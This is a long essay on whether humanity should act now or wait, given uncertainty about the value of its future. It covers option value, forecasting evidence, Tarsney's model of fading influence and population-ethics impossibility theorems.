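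The researcher Lukas Gloor makes a similar argument in an essay on priorities for people who care most about preventing suffering. In a passage reproduced in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, he writes that the main worry is that events will pass a point of no return before careful, well-meaning thinkers are in charge, not that such people will run the future.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also estimated the option value that remains. In their model, the value of the future had a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and the option value was 0.07. If those values follow a bell curve centred on zero, successors who could reliably cancel every bad future would provide an option value of about 0.22, roughly three times as much. The estimate is not negligible, but they stress that it depends heavily on one's moral and empirical views.

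### How reliable would later people have to be?

One can put this objection into MacAskill's model. Let q be the chance that people who learn that continuing is bad would stop. If they don't stop, they continue to the end. Let b be our present credence that continuing is bad, and let V be the size of the stakes, 2 × 10¹⁴. The first 300 years hardly affect the result and can be left out. Waiting then has an expected value of

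(1 − b)V − b(1 − q)V

Here (1 − b)V is the expected gain from a good future, and b(1 − q)V is the expected loss from a bad future that people fail to stop. Extinction now has a value of zero, so for b above one half, waiting is better only if

q > (2b − 1)/b

At MacAskill's credence of 80 per cent, q must be more than 75 per cent for waiting to have a positive expected value. If q were only 50 per cent, the expected value would be −4 × 10¹³, a loss as large as the gain in the original model.

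| Credence that continuing is bad | Least chance that later people would stop |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 70% | 57% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 99% | 99% |

If someone's credence that new lives are bad is below one half, continuing is better than extinction even if nobody would ever stop. Above one half, the trust they need in later generations to stop rises quickly with their credence. MacAskill offered the argument to people who think extinction would be good, and for it to work, the most pessimistic of them must be nearly certain that later generations would end humanity, or come close to it, on learning that they should. The original model set this probability, q, at 100 per cent, so even near-certainty that new lives are bad made no difference.

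Later people could also wrongly end a good future. Rozendal points out that if a small altruistic group could later end a bad future, a small ambitious group could also end a wonderful one. If there is a 10 per cent chance that later people would stop when continuing is good, the threshold at 80 per cent credence rises from 75 to 77.5 per cent.

Governments decide whether to spend a little more on making extinction less likely, and nobody has to choose between immediate extinction and 300 years of research. But if everything else stays the same, a small reduction in risk adds a small chance of the same gamble, so whether the reduction is good or bad depends on whether the gamble is.

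The likely value of q depends on why the future would be bad. If the rulers of an empire keep billions of people in misery, the only people with the power to stop it are the ones causing it, so q is close to zero. But philosophers in a free and kind society might establish that every new life makes the world worse, however happy the person is. Decent and capable people could then be living in a bad future through no fault of their own.

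Rozendal's objection is strongest when we fear that later people will behave badly, and weaker when we are unsure how to value a future in which they behave well. MacAskill's model deals with the second case, because the value of a life in it depends only on which moral view is correct, not on how anyone behaves. The objection is therefore weaker against the model than against a general policy of trusting our descendants.

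Even in the kindly society, it is hard to believe that q would be above 75 per cent, because people who enjoy their lives and love their children would have to give up having descendants over a philosophical argument. MacAskill suggests that they might more realistically reduce the population by a large amount. Value in the model is proportional to the number of lives, so a certain cut of three-quarters in future births is as good as a 75 per cent chance that they would stop altogether. Such a cut is less frightening than stopping altogether, but it is still a great deal to ask of people.

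### Improving the future without ending it

Later generations would usually have better options than extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that people developed factory farming to satisfy a taste for meat, and the enormous harm to animals is a side effect. A future society that found it was causing suffering on a vast scale could end the suffering and continue to exist.

If people who recognise a bad future and act on it can make it as good as it would otherwise have been bad, the threshold halves. Someone who is 80 per cent confident that the future is heading for disaster then needs q to be above only 37.5 per cent. The threshold doesn't fall if new lives are bad in themselves, because then people can improve the future only by reducing the number of new lives.

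We risk counting later people's corrections twice. If we expect them to put things right, that should already have made us more optimistic about the future. The credence b therefore has to describe where the future is heading before anyone corrects it. Someone who is 80 per cent confident that the future will be bad even after later people's corrections has already counted most of q, and cannot add option value on top.

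Some option value remains even on the critics' account. Rozendal allows for fringe cases in which a wise and powerful humanity has good reason to think extinction would be better. Gloor mentions several other sources of option value. Some risk of suffering would remain after a long reflection, and people could then reduce it. They might also discover that they had misjudged where suffering comes from, for example because failing to act causes much more of it than acting does. If many people come to value happy lives after reflecting, the future will probably contain more happy lives than we would now guess.

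Gloor concludes that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, but that a credence of 1 to 20 per cent in views that put more weight on creating good lives is not enough to make prevention a top priority. MacAskill's example uses 20 per cent, the upper end of that range.

### Would reflection bring people to agree?

A more hopeful reply is that people who have time to think will tend towards the same values, and that these will be good. If so, q might be high in most futures where humanity survives.

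Brauner and Grosse-Holz give some reasons for moderate hope by comparing what later people will want with what we would want after ideal reflection. Later people will probably be more intelligent and have more time, more evidence and better philosophy. If they care about moral reflection, their values should end up closer to our considered values than to the opposite. If they don't, their values may drift, but people can value so many different things that they are far more likely to want something we find neutral than exactly what we find bad. People who are merely indifferent to what we value can still do great harm as a side effect of pursuing their own aims.

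Bostrom has made the stronger suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would in time approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes near enough. On this view, a civilisation good enough to reach 1 per cent of the possible value would go on to reach perhaps 90 per cent.

One economic argument for leaving this judgement to later generations is that if people became immensely rich, even those with only a weak wish to do good would spend almost everything on it. People's selfish wants are mostly easy to satisfy, so each extra unit of wealth adds less and less to their own comfort, while there is always more good to do.

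MacAskill and Assadi don't find this convincing. Some selfish wants may be just as hard to satisfy, such as the wish to live as long as possible. Others can be satisfied when one person has them but not when many do. If many people want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. And people who do spend their wealth on moral aims may have the wrong ones, such as filling the universe with temples to their favoured god.

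Even if later generations learn what is right, they might not act on it. MacAskill and Assadi imagine an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it if doing so would change their mind. People could also bind themselves to use their resources for their original purpose, whatever they later come to believe. Even without a dictator, different groups might divide up outer space, and only some might use their share well.

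Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, think agreement is unlikely whether or not there are moral truths to discover. Such truths may be too strange to motivate people, and without them, people who start with different values have little reason to reach the same views. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more plausible that some people will converge and then bargain with the rest. A minority who cared about doing good could trade for what matters most to them. But groups could also threaten what others value, and carrying out those threats could wipe out the gains from trade.

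*Convergence and Compromise* does not rule out excellent futures. It points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Forethought's own summary of the paper, says that people are very unlikely to reach a near-best future by default and would have to try hard to bring it about.

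The case for waiting only requires people who can recognise a future that is worse than nothing and avoid it. That is much easier than achieving a near-best future, and people who disagree about what is ideal might still agree about torture or slavery. But most of these doubts apply here too. A dictator who refuses to listen to moral arguments won't listen to those against torture, and a group that has secured its own part of space doesn't need to care what others think. So we have some reason to expect q to be well above zero, but much less reason to expect it to be as high as a pessimist needs.

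### Difficulties with the long reflection

The long reflection is meant to give later people the ability and the motivation to change course, and if it happened, it would answer much of Rozendal's objection. The difficulty is getting there, and Gloor doesn't think a long and careful reflection is even the most likely outcome. Its supporters also treat it as an open question. MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, cites the research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which includes the questions of whether such a period would be warranted and, if so, how people should carry it out.

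One practical problem is enforcement, because everyone would have to refrain from settling space for thousands of years, including people who had finished reflecting and were impatient to start. A single group that left early could claim territory that the others could never recover. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* also quotes, adds that distant settlements could find it very hard to coordinate afterwards on any moral priority.

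An authority strong enough to prevent this for 10,000 years would be one of the most powerful institutions in history, and nobody could be sure that it would step down at the end, so people trying to postpone a lock-in might create one. MacAskill and Assadi's strong world government is an example of a lock-in that does more harm than the extinction risk it removes.

Option value also depends on who does the reflecting. One commenter on the same essay argues that a future under thoughtful human control could still be terrible, because many people have values the commenter finds horrifying. They might support harsh retribution, punish outsiders or dissenters severely, or accept a risk of immense suffering in exchange for a chance of immense happiness. The commenter thinks option value is most convincing when one will make the later choice oneself, because humanity as a whole might well choose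 the opposite.

The economist Robin Hanson rejected the proposal altogether in a 2021 post. A participant in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* thinks the disagreement is really about values. Hanson has described an "Age of Em", a society of human minds copied into computers. The participant thinks this society would contain very little of what we value, but Hanson doesn't regard it as undesirable. Someone who has no strong wish to steer the future by present human values will see the drawbacks of a long reflection and little reason to accept them. If the participant is right, this is a problem for MacAskill's hope that people with very different values could all support the plan.

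### What the critics recommend

The critics who raise these objections don't conclude that we should let humanity die out. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* says explicitly that its lesson is to put some effort into making the future better if humanity survives, not to consider increasing extinction risk. Rozendal rejects the claim that option value is large, as do Brauner and Grosse-Holz, but all three still find other reasons to reduce the risk.

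One of those reasons is that extinction might not leave the universe empty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that another species on Earth could develop a technological civilisation, or that extraterrestrials could settle the space we would have used. They expect such civilisations to share fewer of our considered values than our own descendants would. Extinction could therefore have a negative expected value, which would make waiting easier to justify. Suppose the civilisations that replaced us would on average be a fifth as bad as a bad human future, whether humanity ended now or after the research. For someone who is 80 per cent confident that continuing is bad, waiting would then be better if q were above 62.5 per cent, instead of 75 per cent.

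The extended model also shows why the critics want effort to go into the quality of the future. For someone with MacAskill's credences who thinks that q is 90 per cent, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about 2.4 × 10¹¹ good lives, while raising q by one percentage point is worth 1.6 × 10¹², more than six times as much. At even credences the two are worth about the same. The calculation leaves out how hard each would be to achieve, but it gives anyone who relies on later generations to correct our mistakes a strong reason to help them become able and willing to do so, for instance by postponing lock-ins or making sure that no single group controls them.

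## Can empirical uncertainty be reduced in time?

Later generations will know many facts that we do not. Whether that is a reason to wait depends on which facts we need for a decision and how long they would take to discover. Astronomers can measure how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody has a comparable way to find out what society will be like in a thousand years.

### Questions that research can narrow

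Asteroids are an encouraging case. Past impacts left craters that geologists can count and date, and asteroids follow orbits that astronomers can often calculate decades ahead. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, and by 2011 it had done so. Astronomers can sometimes determine within days whether a particular asteroid is a threat. In February 2025 NASA put the chance of a smaller asteroid, 2024 YR4, hitting the Earth in 2032 at about 3 per cent. Within a week, further observations had brought the figure close to zero.

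Climate scientists have made slower progress on climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Jule Charney, estimated it at between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The UN's climate panel gave a range of 2 to 4.5 °C in 2007, but in 2013 it returned to the 1979 range, even though scientists understood the climate far better by then. In 2021 the panel narrowed the range to between 2.5 and 4 °C, after researchers combined evidence from clouds, recorded warming and ancient climates.

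The range therefore halved in 42 years. During that time the concentration of carbon dioxide rose from about 337 to about 416 parts per million, so anyone waiting for a precise figure before cutting emissions would have waited through most of the increase since the Industrial Revolution.

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 1.2 °C. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour add to this, and if they supply a fraction f of the total warming, the total is 1.2/(1 − f). When f is 0.6, the total is 3 °C, and an error of 0.1 either way gives a range of 2.4 to 4 °C. When f is 0.7, the same error gives a range of 3 to 6 °C. So scientists can measure the feedbacks quite well and still be unable to rule out severe warming.

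Research can also mislead people for a time. In 1979 the National Academy expected industrial chemicals to eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer. By 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent, based on newer models. A year later, British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The models had left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds. A government waiting for the science to settle would have felt most reassured just before the Antarctic losses were reported.

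### Events that have never happened

Scientists could check these estimates against observations of asteroids, temperatures and ozone levels. They can't check estimates of human extinction risk in the same way, because human extinction has never happened and would leave nobody to learn from it.

Suppose a dangerous technology has existed for 80 years without destroying humanity. If it carried a 1 per cent risk of doing so each year, the chance of surviving this long would have been about 45 per cent (0.99⁸⁰). If the yearly risk were 1 in 10,000, the chance would have been about 99 per cent. Our survival favours the lower figure by only a little more than two to one, even though one risk is a hundred times the other. Another 50 years of survival would favour it by a further factor of 1.6, but if the higher figure were correct, there would be a 39 per cent chance of a catastrophe during those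 years. The record may be even weaker evidence than this, because survivors will never find an extinction in their own history.

Researchers can learn more about a catastrophe by studying its steps separately, such as how much sunlight the smoke from a nuclear war would block and how far harvests would then fall. Rozendal discusses a later step, which is whether the last few people would die out or rebuild if a disaster killed nearly everyone. Most scholars who have considered this think that a fairly small group could at least partly rebuild civilisation, perhaps living at first on fish, stored food or mushrooms.

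Smaller disasters offer some evidence too. Rozendal points out that when one system produces events of many sizes, the small ones are more common, as with storms and hurricanes. Global disruption should therefore be more likely than the collapse of civilisation, and collapse followed by recovery is probably more likely than extinction. But this only ranks the outcomes by likelihood. Each might be a hundred times less likely than the one before, or only slightly less likely.

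Evidence is scarcest for questions about the distant future. Tarsney (2020) points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that some predictions about it are easy. For example, we can be confident that the observable universe will contain more than a hundred stars in a billion years. But this doesn't help us decide what to do, because we can hardly affect the number of stars. To choose between two policies, we need to predict how they would change something that matters.

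Predictions of that kind depend on technologies, institutions and kinds of mind that do not exist yet. Tarsney notes that nobody 200 years ago could have imagined the existential risks that most concern us now, such as nuclear war and engineered pathogens. It also matters whether another civilisation would replace us if we died out, and plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude.

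### Fragile estimates and crucial considerations

An estimate is fragile if a little new evidence could change it a lot. Rozendal illustrates this with an urn that holds three balls, each of them blue or green. You draw a ball three times, putting it back each time, and see blue twice and green once. Your best guess is that the urn holds two blue balls. If you initially thought every possible number of blue balls was equally likely, the probability that you are right is now two-thirds.

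Suppose you draw 27 more times and have now seen blue 19 times and green 11 times in total. Your best guess is the same, but its probability is now 99.6 per cent. One more green ball would lower this only to 99.2 per cent. After the first three draws, it would have lowered the probability from 67 to 50 per cent. If you could win $100 by guessing correctly, it would be worth paying up to $33 to see inside the urn after three draws, but only about 40 cents after thirty.

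Estimates of the value of the long-term future are more like the guess after three draws. An expected value calculation uses the best guess and does not reflect how much evidence supports it, so a large positive result could easily become a large negative one. This makes further evidence extremely valuable, though no easier to obtain.

In another of Rozendal's examples, a medical facility cures half its patients and tortures the others in experiments. Your friend is in a coma, and you have an hour to choose between two wards for them. By the deadline you have learned only that someone who works on one of the wards is vegetarian, which might be a sign of moral concern. You know that with more time you could have found out which ward was which, and that would have been worth almost anything to you, but you have to choose without knowing.

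A single discovery can sometimes reverse a judgement. Bostrom calls a consideration crucial if it radically changes the expected value of pursuing some major goal. Rozendal's earlier thought experiment imagines a proof that suffering takes far less energy to create than happiness. Such a proof would be a crucial consideration for the goal of preventing extinction.

Several such discoveries may lie ahead, and making only some of them may leave us no nearer the right answer. Suppose there are three, and each reverses the previous verdict. Someone who starts by thinking that human survival is good will think it bad after the first discovery, good after the second and bad after the third. After two discoveries, this person knows much more but holds the same mistaken view as at the start. We do not know how many crucial considerations remain, so finding one more might not make us much more confident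 in our verdict.

### How well do people forecast?

*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), the published version of Tarsney's paper, cites several studies which found that accuracy falls as forecasters look further ahead. One study concluded that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' predictions about politics and economics declined towards chance about five years out, although Tarsney notes that the predictions were still significantly better than chance.

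We can learn little from these studies about the next thousand years. Luke Muehlhauser's survey counted anything over ten years as long-term, and many of the forecasts it covered were vague or gave no probabilities. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that looked more than a century ahead. There are also theoretical reasons for doubt. In some complex systems, tiny differences now lead to very large differences later. If human societies behave like this, better measurements may extend the range of our forecasts only slightly.

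In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions, organised an unusually large tournament to forecast existential risks. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part over four months. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The tournament rewarded them for good forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

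Months of debate did little to bring the experts' and superforecasters' estimates closer together. At the end, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. Each group had heard the other's arguments and had a financial reason to take them seriously.

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress in artificial intelligence. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to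 cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat the two simple rules of predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. An existential catastrophe would be a sharp break with the past, so neither rule could ever predict one.

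The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views about long-term risks. Their record so far therefore gives us little reason to prefer either the experts' 6 per cent or the superforecasters' 1 per cent. The institute will learn more in 2030, when it can test whether people who are good at forecasting five to eight years ahead have distinctive views about existential risk.

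In a later project, the institute studied why people disagree so much about AI by bringing together 22 forecasters, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected one of the best of these to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years, with the sceptics putting the chance that AI would severely harm humanity at 30 per cent and the worried group at 40 per cent. Some of their disagreement is therefore about how soon the danger will arrive, and the next few years will provide only weak evidence about that.

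### Tarsney's model of fading influence

Even if we knew what would help humanity over the next thousand years, later events might undo the effect. Tarsney models this by comparing spending $1 million on public health programmes, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing the risk of extinction.

Tarsney deliberately makes weak assumptions about what the second option achieves. He supposes that all of humanity's labour over the next thousand years could raise the chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of this labour, so it raises the chance by p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

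After the first thousand years, something may happen that makes our earlier survival irrelevant. A later catastrophe could destroy civilisation anyway, or, if humanity had died out, another civilisation could take its place. If there is a constant yearly chance r of such an event, the chance that our influence lasts t years is e⁻ʳᵗ. The expected value of the spending is then

EV = p × ∫ v(t) e⁻ʳᵗ dt

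where v(t) is the value that civilisation would produce in year t. If humanity stays on Earth, v(t) is constant at about six billion years of healthy life per year, and EV is roughly proportional to 1/r. If humanity spreads through the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars it reaches grows with the cube of time. EV is then roughly proportional to 1/r⁴ over much of the relevant range, so making r ten times smaller makes the spending ten thousand times more valuable. With 300 million people living around each star, Tarsney's assumptions give these results:

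| Yearly chance of an event that ends our influence | Years of healthy life if humanity stays on Earth | Years of healthy life if humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12 | 330 million |

If humanity settles other stars, reducing extinction risk beats the health programmes when r is below about 1 in 7,400. If humanity stays on Earth, r must be below about 1 in 80 million.

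No foreseeable research will establish the true value of r, which describes the dangers that civilisation will face more than a thousand years from now. Tarsney thinks r is probably below 1 in 100 per year, but sees no clear reason to rule out values so small that our influence would last for trillions of years.

The model suggests that we should not wait until we know more about r. Suppose that humanity will settle other stars, and that we are 99 per cent confident that r is 1 in 1,000 and 1 per cent confident that it is 1 in 100,000. Reducing extinction risk then has an expected value of about 3.3 million years of healthy life, 330 times that of the health programmes. If we could learn r before choosing, we would give the money to the health programmes in the more likely case and gain about 10,000 years of healthy life. The information is therefore worth about 9,900 years, or 0.3 per cent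 of the expected value of acting at once. Waiting for it would not be worthwhile if the delay reduced that expected value by more than 0.3 per cent.

This result depends on the assumption that survival is good. In the example, the worst outcome is wasting money that could have paid for health programmes. If the future might be terrible, preventing extinction could do enormous harm, and learning which kind of future to expect could be worth far more than learning r. But learning this would require evidence about the lives of people in the distant future, which is even harder to obtain.

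Tarsney is also uneasy about how much the result depends on unlikely scenarios. The case for reducing extinction risk may rest on a combination of events with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ or less on pessimistic assumptions, and perhaps 10⁻⁸ or more on more optimistic ones. Better forecasts could change these figures but would not settle whether such small probabilities should decide what we do.

### Evidence that comes only from acting

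In *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, Sweder van Wijnbergen and Tim Willems recommend emission cuts even to climate sceptics, and show why a sceptic who waits may learn nothing. If emissions stay at a level where the greenhouse gas and natural explanations of warming predict the same temperatures, a policy-maker can keep measuring without finding out which is right.

In one of their illustrations, the planet warms by 2 units in each period, and the weather can add or subtract up to 0.6. If emissions fall by 30 per cent, the first explanation predicts warming of 1.4 units and the second still predicts 2. With weather, the range is 0.8 to 2.0 under the first and 1.4 to 2.6 under the second. The policy-maker has an even chance of observing warming that fits only one explanation. After a cut of 60 per cent the ranges no longer overlap, so a single period would show which explanation is correct.

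A period in this model is about 15 years, because random variation in the weather hides the effect for roughly that long. An earlier draft of *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* adds that governments could learn enough by emitting less, without removing any greenhouse gases. A sceptic might have reason to cut emissions more deeply than someone who is already convinced, because the sceptic also gains the information.

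Something similar happened with acid rain. In the 1960s people in Norway found that more and more lakes and streams were becoming acidic, and they argued fiercely about whether pollution was to blame. Governments drastically cut sulphur emissions before the argument was over. Several years later the water became less acidic, which persuaded even the sceptics.

The model is deliberately simple, with only two explanations and a single decision-maker, and it leaves out money that governments could not recover if the cuts proved unnecessary. Van Wijnbergen and Willems suggest a temporary carbon tax to limit that loss. The UN's climate panel has since called the human influence on warming unequivocal, so policy-makers no longer need this experiment. The experiment also could not have shown exactly how sensitive the climate is, which van Wijnbergen and Willems thought much harder to learn.

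Some measures against existential risk produce evidence in the same way. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Astronomers could not have predicted this change accurately from observation alone, because it depended on how much rock the impact threw out. Other measures produce less evidence. If a government stops an outbreak early, nobody can be sure how bad it would have become.

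### Will better forecasting and AI bring the answers sooner?

There are reasons to expect faster progress than in the past. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so combining forecasts is an easy way to improve accuracy. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts about AI roughly every month. Regular forecasts on questions that are answered early should make it easier to see who is reliable and where people go wrong.

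AI may make a larger difference. The tournament's participants were surprised by how quickly AI systems learned to solve hard mathematical problems, and by 2026 these systems were doing a growing share of scientific research. They should help most where researchers already have data or can run experiments and simulations, as with asteroid orbits, clouds or the spread of a new pathogen. Estimates in these fields once took decades to improve and might now take years.

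AI could also help with some crucial considerations. For example, if a theoretical proof could show how much energy it takes to produce happiness compared with suffering, AI systems might find that proof much sooner than people would. But the proof would have to start from an account of which physical processes feel good or bad, and researchers have no agreed way to test such an account.

AI is less likely to resolve questions about what society will be like in a thousand years. Forecasters improve by comparing their predictions with what happens, and neither people nor AI systems can do that for the year 3000 in time to use the result. Faster research also brings new technologies sooner, and these change the society that forecasters are trying to predict. The tournament's participants made some of their largest errors when forecasting AI only three years ahead.

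## Can moral uncertainty be reduced in time?

Even if we could forecast the year 3000 perfectly, we would need to know how to weigh good lives against bad ones to judge whether that future was good. Rozendal thinks philosophers are unlikely to agree on this any time soon. Every known theory for comparing populations of different sizes has implications that many ethicists find unacceptable, partly because some of the principles that people find most plausible contradict one another.

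### An impossibility theorem, step by step

Most people who think about the value of populations are drawn to two principles, which Arrhenius defines in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000). The Mere Addition Principle holds that adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make an outcome worse. The Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle holds that a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal population of the same size with lower average well-being.

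Most people also want to avoid what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living. But the two principles lead straight to it:

| Population | Who is in it | Average well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 | 100 |
| B | the same 10 billion at 100, and 990 billion more at 1 | 1.99 |
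| C | 1,000 billion people at 2 | 2 |

B is A with extra people whose lives are worth living, so by the Mere Addition Principle it is not worse than A. C has as many people as B, but they are all equally well off and their average welfare is slightly higher, so by the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle C is better than B. If B is at least as good as A, and C is better than B, then C is better than A. The same steps work however good the lives in A are, as long as we add enough people.

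Anyone who wants to avoid this result must give up either one of the principles or the assumption that we can rank all populations consistently from worse to better. The total view accepts the result. Rival views avoid it, but each has a drawback.

Critical-level theories reject the Mere Addition Principle because they imply that a new life improves the world only if its well-being is above some positive level. Suppose that level is 10. Adding a hundred people at 8 then makes the world worse by 200, while adding one person in misery at −50 makes it worse by only 60. On this view, it is better to create the miserable person than the hundred people whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius calls this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion.

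The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a theory that gives less weight to each additional person as the population grows. It has the same problem. In one of Arrhenius's examples, the world contains one person with a welfare of 100. Under Ng's theory, adding two people with a welfare of 1 each gives the world a value of about 92, while adding one person with a welfare of −1 instead gives it a higher value, about 94.

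Theodore Sider described a theory that keeps the Mere Addition Principle by counting the best-off person in full and each person below them for less. Suppose each person counts for half as much as the one above. Two people with well-being of 10 each are then worth 10 + 5 = 15, while one person at 14 and another at 4 are worth 14 + 2 = 16. The second population is less equal and has less total well-being, but the theory ranks it higher. Sider did not endorse the theory, because it has implications like this one.

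Arrhenius then proves a more general result that does not rely on the Mere Addition Principle. Any theory that judges populations only by people's well-being and meets three modest conditions must imply the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion or a preference for some unequal populations over better-off equal ones. One condition is that if two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better. Arrhenius's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) reaches a similar result from even weaker conditions.

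*Population axiology* (Greaves, 2017) reviews the main theories and theorems and concludes that choosing a theory seems to mean choosing "which intuition one is least unwilling to give up". A proof can show that we must give up one of our intuitions, but not which one. Two people can accept every step of the argument above and end up further apart, because one decides that the Repugnant Conclusion is tolerable and the other decides that the Mere Addition Principle is false. More argument of this kind would make each person's views more consistent, but wouldn't necessarily bring the two closer together.

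Philosophers disagree about whether the theorems rule out a satisfactory theory, and even about whether the problem is still unsolved. Thomas (2018) argues that some of the theorems use a supposedly egalitarian condition that does not capture what egalitarians believe, and that others depend on a doubtful assumption about the structure of well-being. Thomas also suggests that it may sometimes be vague or indeterminate which of two populations is better. Hyde rejects Arrhenius's result outright in *Rejection of the Impossibility Theorem for Theory X*. The philosopher Simon Knutsson thinks that satisfactory answers already exist, and that people disagree about this mainly because they start from different intuitions, such as about whether one person's happiness can make up for another's suffering.

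### Are philosophers converging?

If moral inquiry reliably led people to the same answers, we might expect to see this in the views of professional philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 931 of them in 2009 in the first PhilPapers Survey. They repeated the survey with a broader group in 2020, and 1,785 people completed it, 23 per cent of those invited.

In 2020 the main approaches to ethics had roughly equal support. About 37 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character. About 32 per cent favoured deontology, which starts from duties and rights, and 31 per cent favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. These figures include respondents who chose more than one approach.

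Some of the largest changes in philosophers' views since 2009 were not towards agreement. *What Philosophers Believe* (2021), a summary of the 2020 survey results, lists shifts among people who took both surveys, including one on the trolley problem, which people had been discussing for about fifty years. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can switch it to a side track where it will kill one. Most philosophers think you should switch it, but opinion had moved towards not switching.

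Philosophers agreed more on some practical questions. About 82 per cent of those asked thought that first-trimester abortion is ordinarily permissible, and 77 per cent would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of pleasant but unreal experiences. The eleven years between the surveys are also a short time in the history of ethics. But none of the 40 questions put to everyone in 2020 was about the value of populations, so the surveys offer no direct evidence that philosophers are converging on the question that matters most here.

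The best evidence of convergence on that question is a joint statement by 29 philosophers and economists, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). They agreed that implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to make a theory inadequate. The group included Greaves, MacAskill, Ord and Tarsney, and also Ng, even though his own theory had been an attempt to avoid the conclusion.

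This is a change, because for decades many philosophers had treated avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion as a requirement for any good theory. Someone who had rejected the total view only because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion should now reconsider it. The signatories agreed to keep more theories under consideration, but not on which theory is correct, or even on whether the Repugnant Conclusion is true. Their agreement may be sensible, but it does not help anyone who is waiting to learn which theory to act on.

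### What an answer would be worth

Moral inquiry could be worth funding even if it is slow. MacAskill and colleagues show this with the example of a charitable foundation that has $10 million to give away. It can buy bed nets against malaria, which provide a year of healthy life for every $100, or 100,000 years in all. Or it can fund campaigns against battery cages. Every $100 spent on these campaigns lets 3,800 hens spend their lives outside cages, or 380 million hens in all.

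The foundation's leader is 99 per cent confident that better conditions for hens have no moral value, and has 1 per cent credence that improving one hen's conditions is worth a hundredth of a year of healthy human life. If the second view is right, the campaigns are worth 3.8 million years of healthy life. At 1 per cent credence, their expected value is only 38,000 years, so on present evidence she should buy the bed nets.

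Suppose she could find out for certain before choosing. She would have a 99 per cent chance of buying the bed nets anyway, and a 1 per cent chance of switching and doing extra good equal to 3.7 million years of healthy life. The answer is therefore worth an expected 37,000 years of healthy life. Providing that many years through bed nets would cost $3.7 million, so she should pay at most that much for the answer, on top of the grant.

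Moral philosophy can't give her certainty. Suppose instead that she reviews the literature, and that the weight of argument favours the correct answer with a probability she can estimate. The value of the review falls quickly as it becomes less reliable:

| Reliability | Chance that the literature favours the hens | Her credence that hens count if it does | What the review is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
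| 100% | 1% | 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 10.8% | 8.3% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | 25.5% | 2.9% | $0.3 million |
| 70% | 30.4% | 2.3% | nothing |

Even if the review is 90 per cent reliable, most verdicts in favour of the hens will be mistaken, because she starts out thinking it very unlikely that hens matter morally. Such a verdict would still change her choice. If the review is only 70 per cent reliable, she would buy the bed nets whatever the verdict.

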